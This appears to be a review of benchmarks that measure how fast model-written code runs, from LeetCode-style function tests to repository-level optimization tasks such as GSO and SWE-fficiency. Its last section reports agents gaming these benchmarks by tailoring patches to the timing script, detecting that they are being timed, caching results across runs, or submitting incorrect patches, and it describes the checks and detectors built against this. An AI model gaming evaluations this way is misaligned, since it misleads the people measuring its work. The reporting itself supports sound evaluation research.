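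Qing and colleagues cap their scores at the human reference so that a few exceptionally fast programs can't make up for many slow ones. For example, speed-ups of 4 and 0.5 average 2.25, but capping the 4 at 1 lowers the average to 0.75. In the terms of *SWEBOK v4*, the cap puts the perfection point at the reference solution, since programs get no credit for being faster than that.

The cap becomes a problem when models start to write faster code than the reference. Two models that always match or beat the reference both score 100%, even if one model's code runs three times faster than the other's. The cap also turns timing noise into a small downward bias. If two timings of a program identical to the reference give speed-ups of 0.98 and 1.02, the cap reduces the second to 1, and the average becomes 0.99 instead of 1.

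### One number or several

The scores so far mostly measure time. A benchmark that also measures memory and energy can combine the results into one number or report them separately. Combining them requires weights. Take two correct programs for the same problem:

| Program | Running time | Peak memory | Time relative to the best | Memory relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 second | 400 MB | 1 | 4 |
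| Y | 2 seconds | 100 MB | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights, X averages 2.5 and Y averages 1.5, so Y is better. If time gets 80% of the weight, X averages 1.6 and Y averages 1.8, so X is better. The order changes when time has 75% of the weight, and the designers can't determine from the measurements which side of 75% to choose. The memory integral has the same problem, though less obviously. When memory use is constant, the integral equals time multiplied by memory, so halving either one has the same effect.

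Rua and colleagues reject a combined score for this reason. They point out that a cloud service may need low running time, a phone low energy use, and a container low peak memory. They use Pareto dominance instead, in which one option dominates another only if it is better on at least one axis and worse on none. Neither X nor Y dominates the other. A third program that took 2 seconds and 400 MB would lose to both, whatever the weights.

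PerfArena applies the rule to models, using running time, energy and peak memory as the axes, and counts only statistically significant differences. To find these, the team draws a random sample of the problems 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the strengths each time. A gap between two models is significant if it is consistent enough across the samples, after a correction for testing all 78 pairs. On the LeetCode problems, GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Sonnet 5.5 because it is significantly better on time and energy and the two tie on memory. No model dominates GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so both are on the top level.

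The result is a set of levels instead of a full ranking, which is less convenient but doesn't depend on a choice of weights. Adding axes makes it harder for one model to dominate another, so a benchmark with many axes may place most models on the top level. PerfArena mostly avoids this because energy closely follows time, so its three axes behave more like two.

A tie in these tests may only mean that there is too little data. GLM-5.3-Flash shares the top level with GPT-6 Astra on the Benchmarks Game tasks mainly because it solved too few cells for the tests to separate them. For the same reason, the claim that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting is slightly too strong. The dominated model could be a little better on an axis where the test found no significant difference, and it would then be the better choice for a user who cares almost entirely about that axis.

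Correctness is not one of the axes. GLM-5.3-Flash has a pass@1 of 31.4% on these tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the failed cells produce no duels and so do not affect its level. Rua and colleagues report pass@1 separately. Making it a fourth axis would move GLM-5.3-Flash off the top level without requiring a decision about how many seconds a correct answer is worth.

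## How efficient model-written functions have proved to be

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's correct programs took on average 3.12 times as long as EffiBench's human-written reference solutions. The slowest took 13.89 times as long, and the highest memory integral was 43.92 times the reference's. GPT-4 still had the lowest average time ratio of the seven commercial models in the study. Whether models' correct code is far slower than a person's depends heavily on who wrote the reference, and there is little evidence about the newest models.

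### EffiBench's factor of three

The first version of the EffiBench paper named GPT-4 Turbo the most efficient model and gave it a much lower average, 1.69. The current version gives GPT-4 Turbo an average of 3.19, so the change of model doesn't explain the difference.

| Result, relative to the reference | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, average time | 1.69 | 3.19 |
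| GPT-4 Turbo, worst time | 45.49 | 27.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023), average time on divide-and-conquer problems | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| The same model, average time on depth-first-search problems | 3.56 | 2.91 |
| The same model, average memory integral on depth-first-search problems | 501.64 | 5.68 |

The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is a fixed model, so its ability can't have changed between the two papers. New samples from it could shift the averages a little, but probably not this much. The references, the tests or the way of running the programs must have changed, and it's unclear which.

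The current averages are also oddly alike. All 42 models, from weak open models that solved a handful of problems to GPT-4, average between 2.59 and 3.44. On the 210 problems that all seven commercial models solved, GPT-4's average is 3.06 and its worst program is at 4.04. The peak memory figures are even more uniform. All seven models average 1.90 times the reference on these problems, and for six of them the highest ratio of any program is 2.05 or 2.06. Programs by different models for 210 problems would normally vary more.

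A fixed overhead in every run of a generated program would produce this pattern. GPT-4's programs ran for 0.37 seconds on average on the shared problems, which at a ratio of 3.06 implies a reference time of about 0.12 seconds. If the harness added a quarter of a second and some 30 MB to each generated program but not to the references, for instance by loading extra libraries, a program identical to the reference would appear to take three times as long and use twice the memory. This is only an inference from the published averages, and confirming it would require rerunning both sets of programs in the same way.

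Two other results support this. When Huang and colleagues used their framework on HumanEval+, 17 open models had average time ratios between 0.71 and 1.08 relative to the canonical solutions. Those solutions only had to be correct, so they may be easier to match. Le and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They timed GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs against EffiBench's references on the benchmark's own tests and found 56 that were significantly faster, whereas Huang and colleagues had found none among the correct programs of any GPT-3.5 version.

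The average of 3.12 is therefore poor evidence of how efficient GPT-4's code is. The worst cases are more convincing, because a fixed overhead that raises a ratio from 1 to 3 can't raise it to 13.89. But only 1.0% of GPT-4's correct programs, or about five, took more than five times as long as the reference.

### Ordinary code and expert code

On ENAMEL, GPT-4 had an eff@1 of 0.454. That was almost as high as the score of HumanEval's canonical solutions, which people wrote without trying to make them fast, but less than half the expert's score. Only the comparison with the expert supports the claim that models are far behind humans.

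The other results from 2024 fit this reading. On Mercury, Du and colleagues found that leading models solved about 65% of the problems but scored below 50% on Beyond, which scores each program by where its speed falls between the slowest and fastest past submissions. Since failures score zero, about 35 of the missing points come from wrong programs and at least 15 from slow ones. Correct programs averaged at most about 0.77 (50/65), so they were typically closer to the fastest submission than to the slowest, with a real but modest gap between them and the fastest.

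In EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues found that correct code was often inefficient and that larger models were not clearly better. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved both correctness and efficiency. They compared models only with other models, so their results don't show how models compare with human programmers.

Coignion and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024. They compared LeetCode solutions by 18 models with human ones and found that the models' code was faster on average, with little difference between models. This is compatible with the results of EffiBench, which also uses LeetCode but takes the most popular solutions on the site's forum as its references. A model can easily be slower than those solutions and still faster than the typical submission, which comes from someone who stopped as soon as the judge accepted the program. The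 comparison with other users also depends on LeetCode's own timings, which Rua and colleagues found too noisy for ranking models.

Later results were also mixed. Rua and colleagues report that Solovyeva and colleagues compared several models, languages and platforms and found that the generated code sometimes matched or beat efficient human solutions but was substantially worse in other settings.

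### A smaller gap in 2025

On EffiBench-X, correct programs from the best model, Qwen3-32B, had an average time score of 88% against the best available human solutions. Qing and colleagues also found that models did better in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in Java, C++ and Go.

The difference between languages has at least two possible explanations. Models may know fewer of the techniques that make compiled code fast, or the slower languages may hide differences in speed between programs. If Python takes 50 milliseconds to start and two programs take 10 and 20, the measured times are 60 and 70, and the faster program's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.17. A compiled program starts much faster, so startup time hides less of the difference.

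Islam and colleagues compared 20 models on 298 LeetCode problems that all the models solved. According to Le and colleagues' summary of the results, the human reference solutions took 74.16 milliseconds on average. The fastest model, DeepSeek-V3, took 75.64 milliseconds, about 2% longer, and the slowest, GPT-4 Turbo, took 147.95 milliseconds, about twice as long.

These are averages of running times, so a few slow programs can raise them a lot. Over all 298 problems, GPT-4 Turbo's programs took about 22 seconds longer than the human reference solutions (298 × 73.79 milliseconds). Four programs that each took five and a half seconds longer would account for the whole difference if the other 294 were as fast as the references. Running all the programs would still take twice as long as running the references, but the average doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo's code was usually slow. The shared problems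 are also presumably among the easier ones, since even the weakest of the 20 models solved them.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the canonical solutions

In their July 2026 re-examination of four benchmarks, Le and colleagues also tested programs by three newer models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the same statistical test as before to count the tasks on which the model's program was significantly faster than the canonical solution.

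On the benchmarks' original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the canonical solution on 150 of the 1,538 tasks. With more demanding inputs, it did so on 680 tasks when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the inputs and on 698 when another model did. The table gives the results for the DeepSeek-V3.1 inputs. Its second column is for the supposedly faster solution that each benchmark supplies.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Supplied fast version | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
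|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 215 | 223 | 118 | 445 |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 97 | 53 | 56 | 69 |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 53 | 37 | 48 | 52 |
| Mercury | 256 | 52 | 83 | 52 | 114 |
| All | 1,538 | 417 | 396 | 274 | 680 |

A model from 2025 wrote faster code than the canonical solution on 44% of the tasks. This suggests that model-written code is not generally far slower than human code, at least when the human code is ordinary.

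The one-sided test puts programs that are equally fast, ten times slower or wrong into the same category, so a model could win on 44% of the tasks and be much slower on all the rest. Le and colleagues don't say how much faster the winning programs were. The new inputs, which their system validated on the canonical solutions, may have favoured the rival programs.

On EffiBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won about twice as often as the supplied fast versions, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, but it may have done so by solving more problems rather than by writing faster programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved fewer than half of EffiBench's problems. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly all of them, its wins could have doubled even if its correct programs were no faster than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Reporting each model's pass@1 next to its wins would show whether this explains the difference.

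In the ENAMEL row, the supplied versions are the expert's. They beat the canonical solutions on 97 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs did so on 69. With GPT-4o's inputs, the counts are 93 and 72. The model therefore beat the canonical solutions about three quarters as often as the expert did. This doesn't show that its code was three quarters as good, because it may have won on different tasks or by smaller margins. Comparing the model's programs directly with the expert's would have been more informative, and the team already had both sets.

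### Thirteen models in PerfArena

Rua and colleagues finished measuring PerfArena's programs in November 2026. Each of the 13 models wrote one program per problem in each of seven languages. The table shows how often the programs were correct and each model's win probability for running time, which is its average chance of winning a duel.

| Model | LeetCode pass@1 | LeetCode win probability | Benchmarks Game pass@1 | Benchmarks Game win probability |
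|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 56% | 98.6% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1% | 54% | 97.1% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.1% | 53% | 31.4% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 92.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 49% | 94.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% |
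| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 46% | 74.3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.4% | 43% | 64.3% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 39% | 78.6% | 29% |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code on both sets of problems. On LeetCode problems that both Astra and the model compared with it solved, the other models' code took between 1.14 and 1.61 times as long, with Grok 4.6 the slowest. On the heavier Benchmarks Game programs, the range was 1.20 to 3.61, with GPT-5.4 mini the slowest. A wider range would be expected on programs that do more work, because an inefficient method slows them down more.

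GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking, but with a win probability of 62%, it still loses nearly four of every ten duels. On LeetCode, statistical tests distinguish it from every other model except Claude Opus 5.5, but they distinguish only 42 of all 78 pairs of models. On the Benchmarks Game, which has just ten tasks, they distinguish 21 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini even counts as tied for the lead there, despite a win probability of 31%, because it solved only 24 of the 70 combinations of task and language.

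The energy ranking is similar, with Gemini 3.8 Flash joining the two leaders on LeetCode. The models differ little in peak memory. On the LeetCode problems, every model wins 49% to 51% of its pairwise memory comparisons. On the Benchmarks Game, GPT-6 Astra uses the least memory, with a win probability of 65%, but only 5 of the 78 model pairs differ significantly.

Even GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem and language. Every model, including the slowest, wrote the best program on at least one measure for some combination of problem and language. A developer who collected a program from each model and kept the fastest would therefore usually get faster code than by relying on any single model. A minority of problems with very large differences probably accounts for much of GPT-6 Astra's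 gap, because for half of the combinations even the slowest correct program took no more than about 2.1 times as long as the fastest.

These results describe what models do by default. The prompt included instructions to solve the problem as a competitive-programming assistant and to think step by step, but no request for fast code. Adding one may not help much. Rua and colleagues cite a study by Cursaru and colleagues in which asking Code Llama for energy-efficient code gave equal or worse results, although Code Llama is a much older model.

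### Whether correctness predicts efficiency

A correctness benchmark may not be enough to find the model that writes the most efficient code. In 2024, Niu and colleagues found no positive relation between how often a model's code is correct and how fast it runs. PerfArena's results are less clear.

Rua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

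| pass@1 compared with the win probability for | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, LeetCode | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Energy, LeetCode | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Running time, Benchmarks Game | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Energy, Benchmarks Game | 0.73 | 0.005 |

Testing four correlations makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. The team therefore applied Holm's correction, which here requires the lowest p-value to be below 0.0125 and the next below 0.0167. Only the energy correlation on the Benchmarks Game remains significant after this correction.

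Rua and colleagues conclude that correctness is a poor guide to which model writes faster code. This fits individual cases. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.6 both solve 98.4% of the LeetCode combinations, but their win probabilities are 49% and 39%. GLM-5.3-Flash fails more than two thirds of the Benchmarks Game combinations but wins 61% of its duels on the rest.

The claim is too strong for models in general. All four correlations are positive, and 0.59 isn't small. With only 13 models, a test can easily miss a real relation of that size. Most of the models also have LeetCode pass rates between 96% and 99%, so small differences in correctness determine much of the ranking. Including weaker models would probably show a closer relation. The practical conclusion is only that, among strong models with nearly equal pass rates, the pass rate is a poor guide to speed.

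### Missing algorithms and missed tricks

A program can be slow because it uses an inefficient algorithm or because it implements a good one inefficiently. Qiu and colleagues tested models separately on the 20 ENAMEL problems that reward a better algorithm and the 75 that reward a better implementation. They concluded that the models struggled to design advanced algorithms and were barely aware of ways to optimize an implementation.

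A missing algorithm may do no harm on small inputs but make a program unusable on large ones. A missed trick usually slows a program by a roughly constant factor at any input size. This slowdown seldom causes a failure, but it adds up in code that runs often.

One of GPT-3.5 Turbo's slow EffiBench programs is for a task about a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9. The task asks for the fewest single-step turns that reach a given combination without passing through forbidden ones. The model used breadth-first search, which examines every combination one turn away from the start, then every combination two turns away, and so on. The reference solution searches from both the start and the target, and stops when the two searches meet.

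If the target is six turns away and no combinations are forbidden, a search from the start alone may have to examine all of the roughly 1,250 combinations within six turns. Only 129 lie within three turns, so two searches that meet in the middle are a better algorithm, examining at most about 260. The model also kept its queue of combinations in an ordinary Python list. Removing the first element of a list makes Python move all the others forward, whereas the double-ended queue in the reference removes it directly. Switching to a double-ended queue is an implementation trick that leaves the search itself unchanged.

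Another example from Huang and colleagues is a program that counts the arrangements of the numbers 1 to n that have exactly k pairs out of order. GPT-3.5 Turbo's solution stores a result for every combination of n and k up to the required values, which is about a million entries when n = k = 1,000. The reference solution keeps only the current row and a list of running totals, or about 2,000 entries. Huang and colleagues say this difference explains why the model's solution had a memory integral 70.62 times the reference's.

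The explanation is incomplete because the size of the table doesn't explain why the program took so much longer. Both programs calculate about n × k results, so the large table shouldn't require many more steps. None of the model's dynamic-programming solutions had more than 2.05 times the peak memory of its reference, so a memory integral 70 times as large must come mostly from a longer running time.

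Inefficient code seems to be spread over many kinds of problem, although Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the least efficient programs used dynamic programming or backtracking, a method that tries partial solutions and abandons those that can't work. Their counts show only three such programs among the ten slowest and five among the ten worst by memory integral. Four of those five used dynamic programming, but that topic covers more than a quarter of the benchmark anyway.

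PerfArena provides indirect evidence about which weakness matters more for current models. In 89.7% of pairings of a model with a LeetCode problem, the model either succeeds in all seven languages or fails in all seven. Speed rankings are less consistent across languages. Claude Opus 5.5's code is fastest in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra's is fastest in the other five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second in C++ but tenth in Python.

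When models are ranked by the speed of their code in two different languages, the rankings agree on 75% of pairs of models on average. Rua and colleagues randomly swapped the language labels within each problem and found that agreement rose to 86%, so the language does affect the ranking. Algorithms are largely independent of language, so a model that knew better algorithms should be faster in every language. The changes in ranking suggest that many of the remaining differences come from how well a model knows each language's fast operations and data structures. The small LeetCode inputs may exaggerate this, because they make differences between algorithms harder to see.

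Researchers, including Huang and colleagues, usually attribute both weaknesses to training data that contains few optimized programs. Rua and colleagues add that model developers mainly optimize for correctness and report progress on it. They also describe a feedback loop in which later models learn from inefficient code written by earlier ones. In earlier work, Rua and Ali estimated that performance anti-patterns, coding habits known to slow programs down, are ten times as dense in model-written Android apps as in human-written equivalents.

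This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary solutions and one on optimized solutions to the same problems, and compare the speed of their code on new problems.

### The missing comparison with people

PerfArena tests the newest models but has no human-written references. Rua and colleagues looked for a suitable set but found none. Their collection of LeetCode problems has human solutions only in Python. The largest open collection in several languages doesn't record where its solutions came from, and it covers at most 29 of the 99 problems in most of the seven languages. The Benchmarks Game has human-written programs, but many are tuned to particular processors and compilers, and many don't run unchanged on the team's machine.

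The results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's code is faster or slower than a good programmer's, because they include no human comparison. A comparison in Python alone would have been possible.

GPT-4 and similar models write correct code that is far slower than code an expert has optimized for speed, but not far slower than human code that is merely correct, as the comparison with ENAMEL's canonical solutions shows. In the best evidence on somewhat newer models, DeepSeek-V3 came within 2% of the human references on fairly easy problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat ordinary solutions on more than two fifths of its tasks. These studies don't compare GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other models of late 2026 with humans, so they can't show whether those models write far slower code than people do.

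The most useful next experiment would compare current models' programs with ENAMEL's expert solutions and with ordinary human solutions, running all of them on ENAMEL's scaled inputs. It should report how often each model's code is faster, equally fast, slower and wrong, and how large the differences are. It would also need some new problems with expert solutions of the same quality, because a model that matched the published solutions might only have memorized them.

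## Efficiency tests on whole repositories and systems code

Performance work on real software usually starts with code that gives the right answers too slowly, somewhere in a project with hundreds of files. Repository-level benchmarks test this kind of work by giving a model a repository, which is a project's source code and its history of changes, and a slow workload, such as a script that processes a large table. The model submits a patch, a set of code edits meant to make the workload faster without breaking the project's existing tests. It usually works as an agent, so it can search and edit files, run commands and time its own changes over many steps.

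Correctness tests can't measure success here, because a patch that changes nothing passes all of them. SWE-fficiency's designers call the work "Pass-to-Pass" in a post on the blog of OpenHands (2026), an open-source agent framework. They add that the usual way of collecting bug-fixing tasks, selecting changes that come with new tests, filters out most performance work.

These benchmarks usually compare an agent's patch with one that a human developer wrote for the same problem and the project accepted. The developer's patch shows that improvement was possible, but the developer may have stopped once the code was fast enough, so an agent can do better.

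### Four collections of slow code

To build *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to scan the histories of popular open-source projects for changes that improved performance. A model also wrote performance tests, which the team ran on the code before and after each change. Manual review left 102 tasks, 70 of them from numpy and pandas, two Python libraries for numerical work and data tables. About 60% of the tasks require edits in a language other than Python, since such libraries run their most demanding computations in compiled code. The agent sees one performance test, but the evaluation runs all of them.

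To build *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 102,241 pull requests, which are proposed changes to projects on GitHub. They timed the projects' own unit tests before and after each suitable change and ended up with 140 tasks. To avoid counting noise as a gain, they estimate each gain conservatively. They reduce the original code's measured times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, and take the gain to be the largest reduction at which the patched code is still significantly faster. If the original takes 10 seconds and the patched code 8, with little noise, the gain is just under 20%. A unit test needed a gain above 5% to enter the benchmark.

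Unit tests make convenient workloads, but developers write them to check correctness and keep them short. In SWE-Perf, the original code takes 0.28 seconds on average. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a separate workload script for each of the 498 tasks in *SWE-fficiency*, which took nearly 200 hours. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads from the expert's patch, but the patch produced no significant speed-up on 47% of these, so the manual work seems to have been worthwhile.

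*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller tasks from systems software, including data compression, database queries and programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The model fills a single slot in a prepared program instead of searching a repository. Each task has a slow baseline and an optimized reference. The team describes the references as expert work but also says that it constructed some of the baselines and references itself. A baseline written to be slow may be easier to improve than code from a mature library.

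| Benchmark | Tasks | Workload | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102, from 10 projects | Model-written performance tests | The developer's patch |
| SWE-Perf | 140, from 9 projects | The project's own unit tests | The developer's patch |
| SWE-fficiency | 498, from 9 projects | Hand-written scripts | The developer's patch |
| PerfCodeBench | 1,854, in 6 languages | A timing program for each task | A slow baseline and an optimized reference |

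### What a four-second patch earns

Suppose the original code takes 10 seconds, the expert's patch cuts that to 2 seconds, and an agent's patch cuts it to 4. The raw speed-up is the original time divided by the new one, so the agent achieves 10/4 = 2.5 and the expert 10/2 = 5.

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the agent makes the code 2.5 times faster and the expert makes it 5 times faster, the agent's speedup ratio is 2.5/5 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the agent beat the expert.

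PerfCodeBench instead measures how much of the gap between baseline and reference a program closes:

(10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

The result can't go below 0 or above 1, and a wrong program gets 0.

If an expert's patch cuts a program's running time from 10 seconds to 2 and a model's patch cuts it to 4, the model's patch fails GSO, which requires at least 95% of the expert's speed, or a time of at most 2/0.95 ≈ 2.1 seconds. SWE-Perf would credit the model's patch with the share of time saved, here 60%, less a deduction for noise.

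| Agent's patch | Raw speed-up | Speedup ratio | Gap closed | GSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing (10 s) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | Fail |
| Breaks a test | None | 0.2 | 0 | Fail |
| 4 s | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Fail |
| 2.1 s | 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Pass |
| 1 s | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Pass |

The 4-second patch saves six of the eight seconds the expert's patch saved, but the job still takes twice as long as it does with the expert's patch. Someone who runs the job once a day would probably care about the seconds saved. For a service that runs it all day, the ratio of run times matters more, because it determines how many machines the service needs.

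SWE-fficiency treats a patch that breaks a test as if the agent had changed nothing. This is reasonable if the maintainers would notice the failure and reject the patch. It also means the penalty for a failure is small when the expert's improvement was small. If the expert's speedup was only 1.1, a broken patch gets a speedup ratio of 0.91.

GSO has several tests per task and combines their speed-ups with the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which looks like a large speed-up. The harmonic mean is about 0.2, so the patch counts as a slowdown.

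### First results and later leaderboards

The best agent in the GSO paper of May 2025 matched the expert on fewer than 5% of tasks. On SWE-Perf, the best agent gained an average of 2.26%, while the experts gained 10.85%. Ma and colleagues report that no agent exceeded 0.23 times the expert's speed-up on SWE-fficiency.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, a different team from the one behind HumanEval, collected the public results up to 30 April 2026. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards:

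| Model | GSO, share of tasks passed | SWE-fficiency score | Median speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

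Agents have improved quickly on GSO. SWE-fficiency's scores suggest that they are still far behind experts, but Claude Opus 4.6's typical patch was about as fast as the expert's (last column).

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's on each of its 498 tasks, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. It first raises any ratio below 0.001 to that value. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, and a task with the minimum ratio adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had the minimum ratio on one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

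Ma and colleagues introduced the floor to keep near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but it is too low to do so. Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of the sum. If the model's patch for that task had matched the expert's, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

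As an experiment, the audit raised the floor to 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.155 to 0.952, and six of the eight submissions changed rank. This floor is too lenient because it gives a useless patch half of the expert's ratio, but the experiment shows that "less than a quarter of expert performance" mostly reflects a few very bad results. Reporting the median ratio and the share of failed patches would be clearer. In SWE-fficiency's own breakdown, 52% of GPT-5.2's patches were correct and faster than the expert's, and 11% failed the tests.

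The two leaderboards also disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of submissions. GPT-5 comes second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency patches with a pass/fail rule like GSO's, the rank correlation with GSO rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The scoring rules therefore explain part of the disagreement, and differences between the tasks presumably explain much of the rest.

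More recent scores are hard to verify. As of June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported SWE-fficiency score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3. That exceeds Claude Opus 4.5's score by about as much as one very bad task can lower a model's score. For SWE-Perf, LLM Stats lists only MiniMax M2.1's self-reported 0.031, or 3.1% if the unit is the same as in the paper. The audit predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models that did best in PerfArena.

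On PerfCodeBench, GPT-5.4 has the highest correct-and-runnable rate, at 71.3%. This is the share of tasks on which a model's program compiles, runs and gives the right output. GPT-5.4 beats the slow baseline on 66.7% of tasks, so its correct programs are nearly always faster than the baseline. GPT-5 has a lower correct-and-runnable rate, 61.8%, but Jing and colleagues report that it matches or beats the reference on 61.6% of "comparable" tasks, the highest share of any model.

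The comparable tasks must be only part of the benchmark, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched or beat the reference on 52.1% of its comparable tasks but wrote a correct program for only 3.9% of all tasks. If a model's comparable tasks are roughly the ones it solved, GPT-5 matches or beats the reference on about 38% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 on about 37%. GPT-5's lead on comparable tasks would then come almost entirely from excluding the tasks it failed.

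The models did worst on GPU programs. GPT-5.4 was correct on 82% of tasks for ordinary processors, averaged over five languages, but on only 2.4% (three of about 125) of tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best CUDA score of the six strong models that Jing and colleagues compared, at 18.4%.

Rates this low may reflect the test conditions as much as the models' knowledge. PerfCodeBench apparently times the program a model returns without letting the model compile and revise it first. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific and machine-learning code, reports that they consistently speed up both CPU and GPU programs. On two sets of computing tasks, the agents did worse when the benchmark withheld feedback on their scores.

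### Where agents lose the speed-up

An agent first has to find the slow code. Ma and colleagues attributed the expert's speed-up on each task to the functions the expert edited. More than 68% of that speed-up came from functions the agent never edited, although the agent edited the same files as the expert over 55% of the time. The 68% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because editing a different function can sometimes produce the same gain.

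Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly succeeded on a pandas task to speed up comparisons of the values in a column, some of which may be missing. The old code converted the results into ordinary Python objects, which are slow to process. The expert avoided the conversion in every case, for a speedup of 20.5. Claude added a faster route only for columns without missing values and achieved a speedup of 2.3, so its speedup ratio was 0.11.

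Even when Shetty and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the expert's strategy, including which changes to make in which files, it succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks at the first attempt. Part of the difficulty seems to be writing the low-level code. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others.

It often avoided the lower-level languages. On one task, the slow numpy operation was written in C. The agent read the C files but didn't edit them, and tried to replace the operation with a Python function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to edit C, but on one image-processing task it miscalculated memory addresses and crashed the program.

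The evidence on larger changes is mixed. In tests by He and colleagues, the best agent nearly matched the expert when a task involved few functions and fell further behind as the number grew. Ma and colleagues found that speedup ratios hardly changed with the length of the expert's patch, and concluded that agents struggle more with where to change the code than with how much to write. Both results could be true, because a long patch may change only one function and a short one may affect several.

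Agents also tend to stop early. On SWE-fficiency they could take up to 100 actions per task, but they typically stopped after 30 to 50 when they fell short of the expert. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent accepts the first measurable improvement instead of looking for a bigger one. In the GSO experiments, three quarters of the runs with a budget of 200 or more steps ended before step 100.

Much of this analysis concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and later agents seem to have a narrower problem. Chen and colleagues examined 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable measurements. For each task, they took the best patch from ten public submissions. That patch matched or beat the expert's on 384 tasks. On 65 of the other 66, it was correct and faster than the original code. The median shortfall on these 66 was 12% to 15% of the expert's speed-up, and about half of the patches used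 the same general type of optimization as the expert. The agents had often found a good idea but applied it less thoroughly than the expert.

Taking the best of ten favors the agents, since no single submission matched the expert on that many tasks. But a developer could collect several submissions and keep the fastest, as with PerfArena's programs.

Agents sometimes find a better algorithm than the expert did. On one GSO task, o4-mini rewrote the code that reads image files to load only the necessary metadata instead of decompressing every frame. This reduced the complexity from quadratic to linear, while the human developer had only added a simple check.

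### Patches that speed up only the benchmark

An agent that can see the workload can tailor its patch to it. Ma and colleagues found patches that assumed the exact array shapes or data types in the timing script and would lose their speedup if the input changed slightly. Other patches were incorrect. One changed a pandas function that should apply a calculation to each group of rows so that it returned the table unchanged. Some agents inspected the running program to detect whether the benchmark was timing it, or stored results from one timed run for use in the next. The team added checks to reject both tricks.

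Shetty and Jain (2025) reported that some of the models' attempts on GSO gamed the benchmark in ways that the correctness tests missed. The rate was 30% for the worst model and typically lower for others. They built a detector that compares each patch with the expert's solution and the tests, and the GSO leaderboard now shows a second score that penalizes detected cases.

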